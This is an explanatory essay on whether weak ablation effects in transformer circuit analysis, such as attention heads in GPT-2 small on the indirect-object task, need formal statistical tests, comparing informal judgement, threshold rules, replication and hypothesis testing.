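# Can weak ablation effects in circuit analysis be judged without a formal statistical test?

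## What an ablation effect is, and four things "significant" can mean

Circuit analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs by its internal parts. An analyst picks one narrow behaviour, disables or replaces parts of the network, and measures how much the output changes. Parts whose removal damages the behaviour become candidates for a *circuit*, a small subset of the network that the analyst claims produces the behaviour.

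Usually a few parts matter a lot and many others shift the output slightly. The procedure doesn't show which of these small effects are real contributions and which are incidental disturbance, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff. Many researchers choose it by looking at a heat map. To rely less on visual judgment, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, counted a part as "detected" when its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean effect. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built formal statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from the literature. Whether a weak effect needs such a test depends on what the analyst means by "significant", which can mean at least four things.

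### The naming task and the parts of the model

The standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early and fairly small language model. In the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the natural next word is "Mary". Because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave", researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. A simple rule solves it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

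GPT-2 small processes a sentence in 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 *attention heads* (144 in total), which move information from one word position to another, and one *MLP*, which works on each position separately. The heads share a running vector at each position, called the *residual stream*. Each head reads from the stream and adds its result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary.

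A *component* is any part of the model that an analyst can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP layer or a direction in activation space. An *edge* is a connection through which one component's output feeds another. Shi and colleagues treat the whole model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers. The graph has very many edges because each component adds to the stream and later ones read from it. A *circuit* is a subset of these edges that leads from the input to the output. Wang and colleagues' proposed circuit for the naming task contains 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called "name movers" copies the remaining name into the prediction.

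To measure how much an ablation damages the behaviour, the analyst needs one number per sentence. This is usually the *logit difference*, the score for the correct answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher score in 99.3 percent of cases. Logits are logarithmic, so a difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of roughly 35 to 1 for Mary over John.

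Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than its rivals, for reasons that matter especially when effects are weak. A component that raises both names equally cancels out of the difference, so components that only establish that some name should come next don't affect the measure. It also changes roughly in proportion to what a component adds to the stream. Probability doesn't, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is worse still, since it changes only when the model's answer flips, which ablating a weak component rarely causes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) adds that accuracy can't show further damage once it reaches its floor, and becomes coarse near its ceiling.

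Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an intervention that breaks the model indiscriminately can also change the logit difference, so they advise checking the two names' scores separately as well.

### Three ways to take a head out

*Ablating* a component means replacing its activation, the vector it normally outputs, with one that lacks the information of interest. The rest of the model then runs as usual with the replacement in place. Three kinds of replacement are common.

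*Zero ablation* replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It needs no further data, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant, and zeroing the head removes that constant too. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

*Mean ablation* replaces the component's activation with its average over a set of reference sentences. For the naming task, Wang and colleagues wrote reference sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, like "When Anna and Tom went for a walk, Kate gave an apple to". No name occurs twice in these sentences, so the average carries no information about which name to drop. An average over ordinary task sentences would have kept the information that *some* name repeats, because one does in every task sentence. They also averaged within each sentence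 template, so that each word position kept its grammatical role.

In *resample ablation* the analyst replaces the component's activation with the one it produced on another, randomly chosen sentence, repeats this for many sentences and averages the results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that this differs from mean ablation, which inserts the average activation instead of averaging the effects of many insertions. For example, suppose a later layer reacts only to values above 5, and the head's output is 0 on half the reference sentences and 8 on the other half. Mean ablation inserts 4, which never triggers the reaction, while resampling triggers it half the time.

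What the ablation removes therefore depends on the replacement. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference sentences and keep what all of them share. It recommends zero ablation for an analyst who wants the circuit to include the components that predict that a name comes next, and mean ablation for one who takes that prediction as given and wants to know how the model chooses between names.

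Any replacement can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the sentence. Spoofing is harm caused by the replacement value itself. That value may lead later layers to treat the sentence as a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream and produce activations unlike any seen in training. Only deletion measures the component's contribution, but a single damage score combines both.

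Many studies also run the swap in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from a corrupted sentence, with some key detail changed, and copies in one component's activation from the clean sentence to see whether the right answer returns. Zhang and Nanda applied their two-standard-deviation rule to effects of this kind. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Breaking a clean run tests whether a component was necessary for the behaviour, while repairing a corrupted run tests whether it was sufficient to restore it.

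### From one sentence to an average

For a single prompt, the *ablation effect* is the change in the output measure when the analyst ablates the component. With the logit difference as the measure and the effect counted as a drop,

effect on prompt i = (logit difference, normal run) − (logit difference, ablated run).

A positive effect means the head was helping. Effects can also be negative. Wang and colleagues found heads that consistently write against the correct name, and knocking one out makes the model more confident in the right answer. The sign convention also differs from paper to paper, because some authors subtract the normal run from the ablated one.

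Analysts don't report a circuit for a single sentence, so they average the effect over n prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) distinguishes this average, which is known, from the average over the whole population of prompts and replacements that the analyst sampled from, which is unknown. A claim such as "this head helps with the naming task" is about the population average, and the known average is an estimate of it.

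Measuring effects directly is slow. Every head needs its own ablated run on every prompt, 144 of them per sentence in GPT-2 small, and the number grows quickly for single word positions or edges. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut that treats the output measure as a straight-line function of each activation. One backward pass through the network yields the *gradient*, a slope for each number in the activation, which gives the change in the logit difference per small increase in that number. The *attribution score* multiplies each slope by the gap between the normal and the replacement activation and adds up the products:

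attribution score = sum of [gradient × (normal activation − replacement activation)].

Suppose a head outputs only two numbers. Normally they are 0.9 and 0.4, the replacement values are 0.6 and 0.3, and the slopes are 0.5 and −0.2. The score is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) − 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.3), or 0.13. An ablated run might give 0.11, and the difference of 0.02 would come from curvature that the straight line misses. Nanda's version starts from the corrupted sentence and estimates the effect of restoring clean activations, but the arithmetic has the same form.

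Attribution patching scores all components at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that it cuts computation about 30,000-fold when scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The scores are approximate, and Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates that slower experiments can check. A weak attribution score is therefore an estimate in two respects, because the method approximates the effect on each prompt and the average over prompts approximates the average over the population.

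### An invented head

The following example is invented, but its scale is realistic. An analyst draws 20 prompts for the naming task, on which GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 3.0. Mean-ablating one of the model's 144 heads lowers the average by 0.08, to 2.92. The effect varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.35. On one prompt the logit difference falls from 3.4 to 2.9, an effect of 0.5, and on another it rises from 2.1 to 2.3, an effect of −0.2.

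The ablation lowers the model's odds in favour of the right name from roughly 20 to 1 to about 18.5 to 1. This effect is weak in two senses. It is less than 3 percent of the logit difference, and it is less than a quarter of its own standard deviation. An effect can be weak in the first sense but not the second, since a head that lowered the logit difference by exactly 0.08 on every sentence would have an equally small effect with no variation.

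### Where chance enters

GPT-2 small is deterministic, so the same sentence with the same replacement activation gives the same logits every time, apart from rounding. If the analyst cares only about these 20 sentences and this one replacement, the average effect is 0.08 and needs no error bar. Uncertainty arises when the conclusion is meant to cover other choices the analyst could have made, such as different sentences or a different replacement.

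The most obvious source of variation is the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues generated theirs by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and another draw would have given different sentences. Nanda shows how much a single sentence pair can mislead. GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John" over "Mary" because "John" is the more common token, and this bias makes up about a third of the total logit difference of around 3. It is unrelated to who gave what to whom, and it cancels when the analyst adds the same sentence with the names swapped. Nanda's demonstration used eight prompts, and he remarks that far more would be better.

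Replacement activations are another source of randomness, because the names in the reference sentences are also random. According to Miller and colleagues, the original IOI study computed its averages from around seven reference examples per template. A different seven would have produced a slightly different mean, and so a slightly different effect. This dependence is clearer in resample ablation, where every replacement is a random draw. This is why Méloux and colleagues describe a component's importance score as a random variable rather than a fixed property of the component.

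Chance also enters through the components used for comparison. To find out whether 0.08 is unusual, the analyst may ablate *random controls*, heads chosen at random and treated in the same way, and a different set of heads would give a different comparison. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured this kind of variation in image classifiers. They removed a block of the network, then added a disturbance of exactly the same size at the same place, with its channels shuffled so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. They repeated the shuffle ten times. For a single block, the damage from the shuffled versions had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08 percentage points of accuracy, which is not negligible when removing a block lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average. The variation mattered much less when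 averaged over many blocks, where counting the shuffles as an extra source of uncertainty widened the overall interval by 4 percent.

An error bar covers only the choices that the analyst varied in computing it. An error bar from resampling the 20 prompts does not account for the choice of reference sentences or controls. If the analyst had ablated all 144 heads and then picked this one for its effect, that selection would be another way for chance to affect the result.

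### The statistical terms in plain words

The *standard deviation* of 0.35 describes how widely the single effects vary from prompt to prompt. The *standard error* describes how uncertain their average is. If the analyst repeated the experiment with a fresh set of 20 prompts, the average drop might be 0.02, and a third set might give 0.15. The standard error is the typical gap between such an average and the true one. It shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so four times as many prompts halve it. The standard deviation instead settles near a fixed value as prompts are added, because it reflects how the head behaves on different sentences. If a plot's error bars are unlabelled, readers cannot tell which of the two they show, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

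A *confidence interval* expresses the uncertainty as a range. If we repeated the whole sampling process many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true value, though any one of them either contains it or does not.

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a precise claim that there is no effect, for instance that the head's average effect over all prompts of this kind is exactly zero. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of an effect at least as extreme as the one observed. A p-value of 0.03 means that a head with no average effect would yield an average at least this far from zero in 3 percent of samples. It is not the probability that the head has no effect, and it does not measure the size of the effect. By convention, many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p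 is below 0.05.

A null hypothesis does not have to be that an effect is zero. Shi and colleagues give an example based on a circuit's *faithfulness*, meaning how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. Their null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit is less faithful than 90 percent of randomly chosen circuits. The analyst draws random circuits, counts how often the candidate is less faithful, and rejects the hypothesis if this happens too rarely. A small p-value then means that the candidate beats more of the random circuits than the hypothesis allows, not that it reproduces the model well, so a correctly computed test can still fail to answer the analyst's question.

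### Four claims behind one word

When an analyst calls the effect of a head significant, the claim may be any of these:

1. The average effect is not zero over the population of prompts.
2. The effect exceeds what ablating an irrelevant component does.
3. The effect is large enough to matter to the explanation.
4. The effect reappears under other reasonable methods.

In the textbook sense, a significant effect is one whose population average is **not zero**, and sampling noise is the only obstacle to establishing this. For the invented head, the population is whatever the generator can produce, which is sentences from certain templates with certain names in them. Heimersheim and Nanda say plainly that results of this kind do not describe the model outside the prompt distribution used. "Not zero" is also a low bar. Every head adds something to the stream, and an average effect of exactly zero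 would be a coincidence, so with enough prompts an analyst could presumably establish a non-zero average for nearly every head in the model. The claim does rule out that the *sign and rough size* of a small measured effect are an accident of the sentences sampled.

**More than an irrelevant component.** Ablation puts the model into a state it would not otherwise have been in, and almost any such change may hurt performance. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* concludes that ablating a head is "not self-certifying evidence of a specific causal role", and recommends controls on held-out data to separate an effect that replicates from arbitrary disruption. Kousar and Zia compared removal with a shuffled disturbance of equal size. In MambaVision, a family of image classifiers, removing a block did measurable damage, but the shuffled disturbance did nearly the same damage.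 In DeiT-Small, a classifier built only on attention, removal was worse than the shuffled disturbance by up to 4.2 percentage points. An analyst who checked only whether removal hurts would have reported the same kind of finding for both models.

Nobody has a list of irrelevant components to start from, so Shi and colleagues add random paths to a circuit and assume that those are unnecessary. Their null hypothesis is that removing a given edge *does* change the circuit's performance more than removing the random paths would, so a significant result means that the edge is superfluous.

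"Significant" can mean **large enough to matter**. A p-value doesn't help here, because the threshold has to come from the explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that an analyst might look for a circuit that restores, say, 90 percent of a model's performance instead of all of it. In the invented example, the logit difference could then fall by 0.3, so the head with an effect of 0.08 could be left out. Four such heads could not all be left out if their effects simply added up, since removing them would lower the logit difference by 0.32. Effects often don't add up, though. In the models Kousar and Zia studied, removing all blocks of one type did between 3.7 and 8.4 times the damage that the single removals would have suggested. And if the analyst claims that *nothing* outside the circuit influences the choice of name, even an effect of 0.08 counts against the claim.

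Saying that an effect is too small to matter is also a positive claim, and a nonsignificant result does not establish it, because a noisy experiment on a handful of prompts will fail to detect almost anything. Kousar and Zia therefore fixed a margin of 0.10 percentage points of accuracy before their main runs, and called the difference between real and shuffled damage negligible only if the whole 90 percent interval fell within that margin. For the smallest MambaVision model, the interval ran from −0.044 to +0.016, well within the margin. But a block whose ablation does little damage cannot show a large difference, so, as they pointed out, an absolute margin is easier to meet for models with robust blocks. When they measured the same differences as a share of the damage, MambaVision looked much like Swin-T, an attention-only model in which they had found block-specific effects in accuracy.

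"Significant" can mean that an effect is **not an artefact of the method**. Miller and colleagues list six decisions that an analyst makes in any ablation experiment on a circuit: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or edges, what to use as a replacement, which word positions to ablate, whether to break a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same set of choices. These choices can change the result. Zhang and Nanda, for instance, found that two ways of corrupting the prompt led to different sets of detected heads on the naming task.

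Méloux and colleagues distinguish this sensitivity to method from sampling variance. Using more prompts reduces sampling error but not sensitivity to the method, so ten thousand sentences under mean ablation give a very precise estimate of the effect of mean ablation only. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Zero and mean ablation remove different information, and a head that supplies a constant but no names should matter under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

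Some of the four claims about the invented head can easily be true while others are false. Suppose the analyst obtains the following results, which are also invented.

| Claim | Further finding | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect is not zero | On 2,000 fresh prompts the average drop is again 0.08 | Yes |
| It exceeds that of an irrelevant component | Ten heads with no known part in the task cause drops of 0.02 to 0.12 | No |
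| It is large enough to matter | The circuit has to preserve 90 percent of a logit difference of 3.0 | No, taken alone |
| It reappears under other methods | Resample ablation gives a drop of 0.07, zero ablation one of 0.30 | The direction does, the size does not |

Other results would reverse the pattern. If the ten comparison heads had all stayed within 0.01 of zero, the head would have stood out clearly from them but still accounted for less than 3 percent of the behaviour. If the average had fallen to 0.01 on the 2,000 fresh prompts, the original 0.08 would have been mostly due to chance in which prompts were sampled, and there would be little reason to discuss the other rows.

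The analyst who stops at 20 prompts has an average of 0.08, a standard deviation of 0.35 and the sample size. These are enough to test whether the average differs from zero and to estimate roughly how large it is. They don't show what other heads do under the same treatment, or what this head does under a different one.

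## The case for judging effects without a formal test

Many researchers would not run a test on an attention head whose ablation has an average effect of 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.35. They would look for larger effects first, measure the head again on more prompts, or check whether its attention pattern makes sense. They think a p-value adds little when the effect is large, and that a small effect needs better evidence than a p-value.

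Large effects clearly don't need a formal test. Suppose ablating a head lowered the logit difference by an average of 1.5, half its normal value, with a standard deviation of 0.35 over 20 prompts. The standard error of the average would be 0.35 divided by √20, or 0.078. The effect would then lie about 19 standard errors from zero and be significant under any reasonable test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly clear result from a search of five Pythia language models for circuits that copy a word from earlier in the prompt. The four larger models got at least 92.9 percent of answers right, and removing the edges of the circuits used to set the search threshold reduced accuracy to zero. Sampling noise can't explain a drop that large, though removing the same number of random edges might also have broken the model.

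### Structure too detailed to be an accident

The fullest defence of informal judgement comes from Olah and Jermyn, interpretability researchers at Anthropic, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. Biologists discovered cells by looking through a microscope, long before cancer researchers counted white blood cells. A hypothesis test works best when researchers already know which few hypotheses to compare. Physicists can design an experiment to compare general relativity with a specific rival theory, but a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy would not have known to consider nuclear physics. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of "features", so Olah and Jermyn expect the field's situation to be closer to that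 of the 1800s physicist.

Olah and Jermyn also distrust the summary statistics that go into a test. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation that look completely different when plotted. Summary statistics for ablation effects can hide differences in the same way. A head that lowered the logit difference by 1.6 on one prompt out of 20 and did nothing on the other 19 would have an average effect of 0.08 and a standard deviation of about 0.35, the same as the invented head's, but would need a very different explanation. Olah and Jermyn admit to having been misled themselves by summary statistics for a new way of extracting features from a network, which looked promising until they inspected the features.

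They propose the "signal of structure" as an informal counterpart of statistical significance. It is a pattern that cannot be an artefact of the measurement or have come from some other source, and so must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody yet understands it. A formal test starts from a stated hypothesis and compares it with a null. Here the observer notices a detailed pattern that nobody predicted, and rules out noise because noise doesn't produce anything so elaborate. Examples include Robert Hooke's drawings of cells and the pattern of weights between curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Such evidence can be valid even if it is cherry-picked, since Hooke's cells would have been real if he had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them.

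Olah and Jermyn count structure in a result as evidence only if it comes from the thing being studied. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier, can look highly structured, but with some methods most of that structure comes from the picture. Heat maps of patching effects have the same problem. Zhang and Nanda's plots for a factual recall task show large effects in the first three layers, which they set aside because the first MLP strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task is.

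The argument doesn't extend to weak effects, because it depends on overwhelming detail and an average of 0.08 is a single number. Olah and Jermyn say that researchers find the striking patterns early and that the work left in a mature field is carefully teasing things apart, which judging a weak head already requires.

### Exploration, and the price of a false lead

Nanda defends informal judgement for exploratory work, where false negatives matter far more than false positives. He presents attribution patching as "an exploratory, hypothesis-generating technique, not a confirmatory technique". Slower patching experiments can rule out an irrelevant head on the list of candidates with a few extra runs, but if an important head is left off, nobody looks at it again. A strict significance threshold would keep out false leads, but it would make things worse overall because it would also exclude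 more components with real but weak effects.

This is a good argument for a generous shortlist, but it doesn't support the claim that the analyst publishes. The real patching experiment produces another average with its own variation, and the analyst still has to decide whether it shows a real effect. That is easy for a head with an effect of 1.5, but for a head at 0.08 the analyst faces the same question as before the check. Weak effects are also the most common, so a generous cutoff admits many of them, and checking them all takes a lot of compute.

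An analyst who is unsure about a weak effect can usually run more prompts. A template generator can produce as many naming sentences as needed, and GPT-2 small runs quickly. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error for the invented head falls from 0.078 to about 0.008, a tenth of the effect, which leaves little doubt about the result. This is probably the strongest practical argument against formally testing weak effects, provided the analyst fixes the new sample size in advance rather than stopping when the result looks good.

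More data isn't always available, however. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tasks for comparing circuit-finding methods. Its multiple-choice task has only 110 training prompts and 50 validation prompts. Computation can also be a constraint. Bayat Makou and colleagues' full extraction took about 736 GPU-hours, which limited how many independent samples and thresholds they could try.

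### The cutoffs in use

Analysts need a rule for which components to include in a shortlist or a final circuit. Four kinds of rule are common, and each compares an effect with something different.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the best-known automated method, uses a fixed threshold to decide which edges to keep. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm, which starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the activation with the one from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the output has moved from the full model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the replacement raises the average divergence by less than a threshold τ, the algorithm permanently deletes the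 edge. On a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC compares each effect with a constant that the analyst picks, and doesn't take into account how much the effect varies between prompts. The constant has no standard value. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used τ = 0.03 on a version of the naming task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values for each model and chose ones between about 0.00025 and 0.0016, based on circuit size and faithfulness. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks differ. In the Pythia models, moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two to three, but changed how well the circuits worked on other kinds of input by at most 5.5 percentage points. That is reassuring about the circuit as a whole,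 but whether a single weak edge is included may depend on a choice that hardly affects performance.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) ranks edges by the absolute value of their attribution scores and keeps the k highest. Because this compares edges only with each other, it keeps k edges even if none of them matters, and it drops an edge that does contribute if it ranks just below the top k. The method also needs a suitable output measure. KL divergence doesn't work because it is at its minimum when nothing has been ablated, so its slope there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

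Ranking is still the usual approach. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, note that most earlier work relied on simple top-n selection or greedy algorithms, which add one high-scoring edge at a time. The benchmark evaluates circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model's components, and combines the results so that the comparison doesn't depend on a single size. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but it doesn't show an analyst which of the nine circuits to believe.

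An *attribution graph* traces the output for one prompt back through features, which are directions in activation space that researchers can often describe in words. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80 percent of that influence. They then keep the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. They call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret.

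Whether a node is kept here depends on its share of a fixed total, so a weak node can be removed because other nodes are strong. The removed nodes may still have effects. They make up nine tenths of the nodes and together account for about a fifth of the influence.

**Distance from the average component.** Zhang and Nanda's two-standard-deviation rule looks the most like a significance test, but its standard deviation is the spread across heads, not across prompts. The rule therefore picks out heads that are unusual among all heads, and a few very strong heads can raise the cutoff for the rest. Suppose 140 heads have effects scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and four more have effects of 1.0 each. The upper cutoff is then about 0.37, so a head with an effect of 0.3 doesn't count. Without the four strong heads, the cutoff would be 0.10 and the same head would count.

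Zhang and Nanda applied the rule to averages over 500 prompts. Every head they detected belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, but with the logit difference as the measure they found only one of the three main name movers. With probability as the measure, they missed head 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11), which pushes against the correct name. Swapping the names in the prompt had already reduced the probability of the originally correct name to 0.03 on average, so restoring this head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The mean effect across heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which put the lower cutoff, two standard deviations below the mean, at −0.027. Head 11.10 would have had to remove almost all the remaining probability to reach that cutoff, and its effect was −0.022. The rule did detect the head under the logit difference, which has no such floor.

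### Evidence from separate sources

None of these rules separates a weak effect from noise, but an analyst can still do so informally by looking for a different kind of evidence. Such evidence corrected the cutoff rule in one case from Zhang and Nanda's work. In some experiments, they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the model's representation of the repeated name. Under two of their three measures, the rule flagged head 0.10, in the first layer, as harmful to the task. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by attending from the second "John" to the first and signaling that the name has occurred twice. Zhang and Nanda looked at the head's attention and saw that this pattern had largely disappeared. They suspect that the noise had disrupted the head. A significance test on the same numbers might well have confirmed the harmful effect, because a test of sampling error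 can't detect a flaw in the intervention.

Ameisen and colleagues treat the pruned graph as a hypothesis and check it by changing features in the original model. For the prompt 36+59, the graph contained one path for the last digit of the sum and another for its rough size. When they reversed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9+9 would give. By the same reasoning, the corresponding experiment on the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, and they caution against reading too much into the exact digits. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect they measured by ablation. This is good evidence that the graph can guide where to look, but it can't settle whether a particular weak edge is real.

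For the invented head, separate evidence might be that it attends to the unrepeated name in nearly every sentence and that its output raises that name's logit. An irrelevant head could do either, but both together with a drop of 0.08 would make it more believable that the head contributes. The sources have to be separate. An attribution score and an ablation effect computed on the same 20 prompts will tend to agree even when both are wrong, because any quirk in the choice of prompts affects both.

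Agreement between different settings has a similar weakness. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes one attribution graph under several combinations of thresholds and keeps the edges that survive them all. In one analysis with three combinations, only 2.5 percent of the edges found under any combination survived all three, and 73 percent survived just one. This shows how much of a published graph can depend on the analyst's settings. But all the versions come from one graph for one prompt, so an edge's survival is no evidence about other prompts. The method also favours strong edges. In a larger analysis, edges that survived all 25 combinations had about 70 times as much influence on average as those that survived only one.

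### Replication is nearly a test

Fresh prompts are the best informal check on whether a weak average is an accident of sampling. Suppose the analyst draws eight new batches of naming sentences, and the invented head's average effect is positive in every batch. If the head had no systematic effect, each batch would be as likely to come out negative as positive, like a coin toss. The probability that all eight agree would be

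2 × (1/2)⁸ = 2/256 ≈ 0.008.

The factor of 2 accounts for the possibility that all eight batches were negative, which would have been equally strong agreement. This calculation is the two-sided *sign test*, one of the simplest significance tests, and 0.008 is its p-value. An analyst who finds eight agreeing batches convincing has in effect applied the test informally.

Writing down the calculation helps, because intuition is a poor guide to how many batches must agree on the direction of an effect. If all three batches agree, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2/8, or 0.25, which is weaker evidence than unanimous agreement may suggest. If seven of eight agree, the p-value is 18/256, or 0.07, which misses the conventional 0.05 threshold.

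A real effect can also easily fail to come out positive in every batch. If the head's true effect is 0.08 and each batch has 20 prompts, roughly 85 percent of batches will be positive, and all eight will be positive only about a quarter of the time. With 80 prompts per batch, the chance that all eight are positive rises to about 85 percent. Counting signs also ignores the size of each batch's effect. If the analyst pools the eight small batches into 160 prompts, the standard error is 0.028, and an average of 0.08 lies almost three standard errors from zero even if one batch was negative.

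The coin-toss comparison only works if the batches are independent and the analyst didn't choose the head because of its results on them, so the original 20 prompts can't serve as one of the eight batches. Even if none of the model's 144 heads had any effect, running the eight batches on all of them would still produce about one head whose measured effect had the same sign in every batch.

Recent work has moved towards this kind of replication. Nikankin and colleagues computed attribution scores on ten samples of the data and found that the sign changed between samples for 9.1 percent of edges in GPT-2 small on the naming task, and for 6.5 percent in Qwen-2.5, another small model, on multiple-choice questions. They then filtered out edges whose sign was not stable enough. The samples were resampled from a single dataset and share many prompts, so agreement across all ten is much weaker evidence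 than agreement across ten independent batches would be. They also computed a 95 percent interval for each edge, but it is too narrow because they divided the spread of the ten averages by √10, when that spread already estimates the standard error. The procedure is therefore better understood as a stability filter than as a test.

On the validation data, the filter improved the circuits' task-performance scores in all six combinations of model and task, but in four of the six it increased the distance between the circuits' behaviour and the full model's. For Qwen-2.5 on the naming task, the distance rose from 0.03 to 0.28. The distance may have increased because edges with unstable signs still contribute to what the full model does, helping on some prompts and hurting on others.

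Bayat Makou and colleagues drew new prompts three times for each condition, and they recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs. The chance that an irrelevant edge passes this rule depends on the size of the circuit. In the smallest Pythia model, the circuit contained about a third of all edges. If each run had picked that many at random, a quarter of all edges would still have appeared in at least two of the three runs. In the 410-million-parameter model, where the circuit contained 4.3 percent of the edges, only about half a percent would have. Two appearances out of three are therefore weak evidence in the first model and fairly strong evidence in the second, and the analyst can't tell which without calculating how many edges would pass by chance.

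## The case for requiring a formal test

Supporters of formal testing want researchers to calculate how often a result would occur by chance rather than guess. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) make the broadest argument for this in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They argue that every interpretability finding is an estimate, so researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against an explicit alternative account of what the network is doing.

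### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels. Using the standard analyses of the time, the researchers looked for voxels whose signal was related to the photographs, and found some that were statistically significant.

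The problem was the number of tests. If none of a scan's 10,000 voxels responds to anything, about ten will still pass a threshold of p < 0.001. Researchers can correct for this by making the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows, but the salmon analysis left that correction out.

The salmon experiment showed that a common analysis could report a response in a brain that had none. It didn't show that brain scans can't detect activity, or that earlier findings were false. The analysis that failed was itself a formal test, so a p-value alone doesn't settle whether an effect is real. The experiment supports using tests that account for the whole search, and trying a method on a case known to have no effect.

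Méloux and colleagues set up such a case with BERT, an older language model, by replacing its weights with random values, which erased what it had learned. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and searched the activations for signs of whether each review was positive or negative. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied were correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences with some success. Méloux and colleagues list earlier studies in which other methods, including circuit discovery, gave plausible explanations of random networks.

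Chance would produce some of the correlations, since about one in 20 unrelated directions will pass a threshold of 0.05. The probe's success is probably not sampling noise, though. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a classifier can recover part of a review's wording from them. More sentences would only make that result more significant. A test against "no relationship at all" can't rule out the mistaken conclusion that the network had learned to represent sentiment, so Méloux and colleagues ask for an explicit alternative, such as a network with random weights, though they consider beating that one a very low bar.

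### Explanations as estimates

To treat an explanation as an estimate, Méloux and colleagues ask the analyst to settle three things in advance. The analyst chooses the questions that the explanation has to answer, such as what happens to the logit difference when a given head is ablated. The analyst also decides what kinds of explanation to allow, for instance circuits made of attention heads, and how to score a wrong answer. Each candidate explanation then has an expected error:

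error of an explanation = average, over the chosen questions, of the gap between the model's true answer and the explanation's answer.

Once these choices are fixed, which explanation has the lowest error is a fact about the model. An analyst who has tried only some of the questions on a limited number of prompts is estimating which one that is. Méloux and colleagues compare a circuit published without any measure of uncertainty to a clinical trial that reports an effect without a confidence interval.

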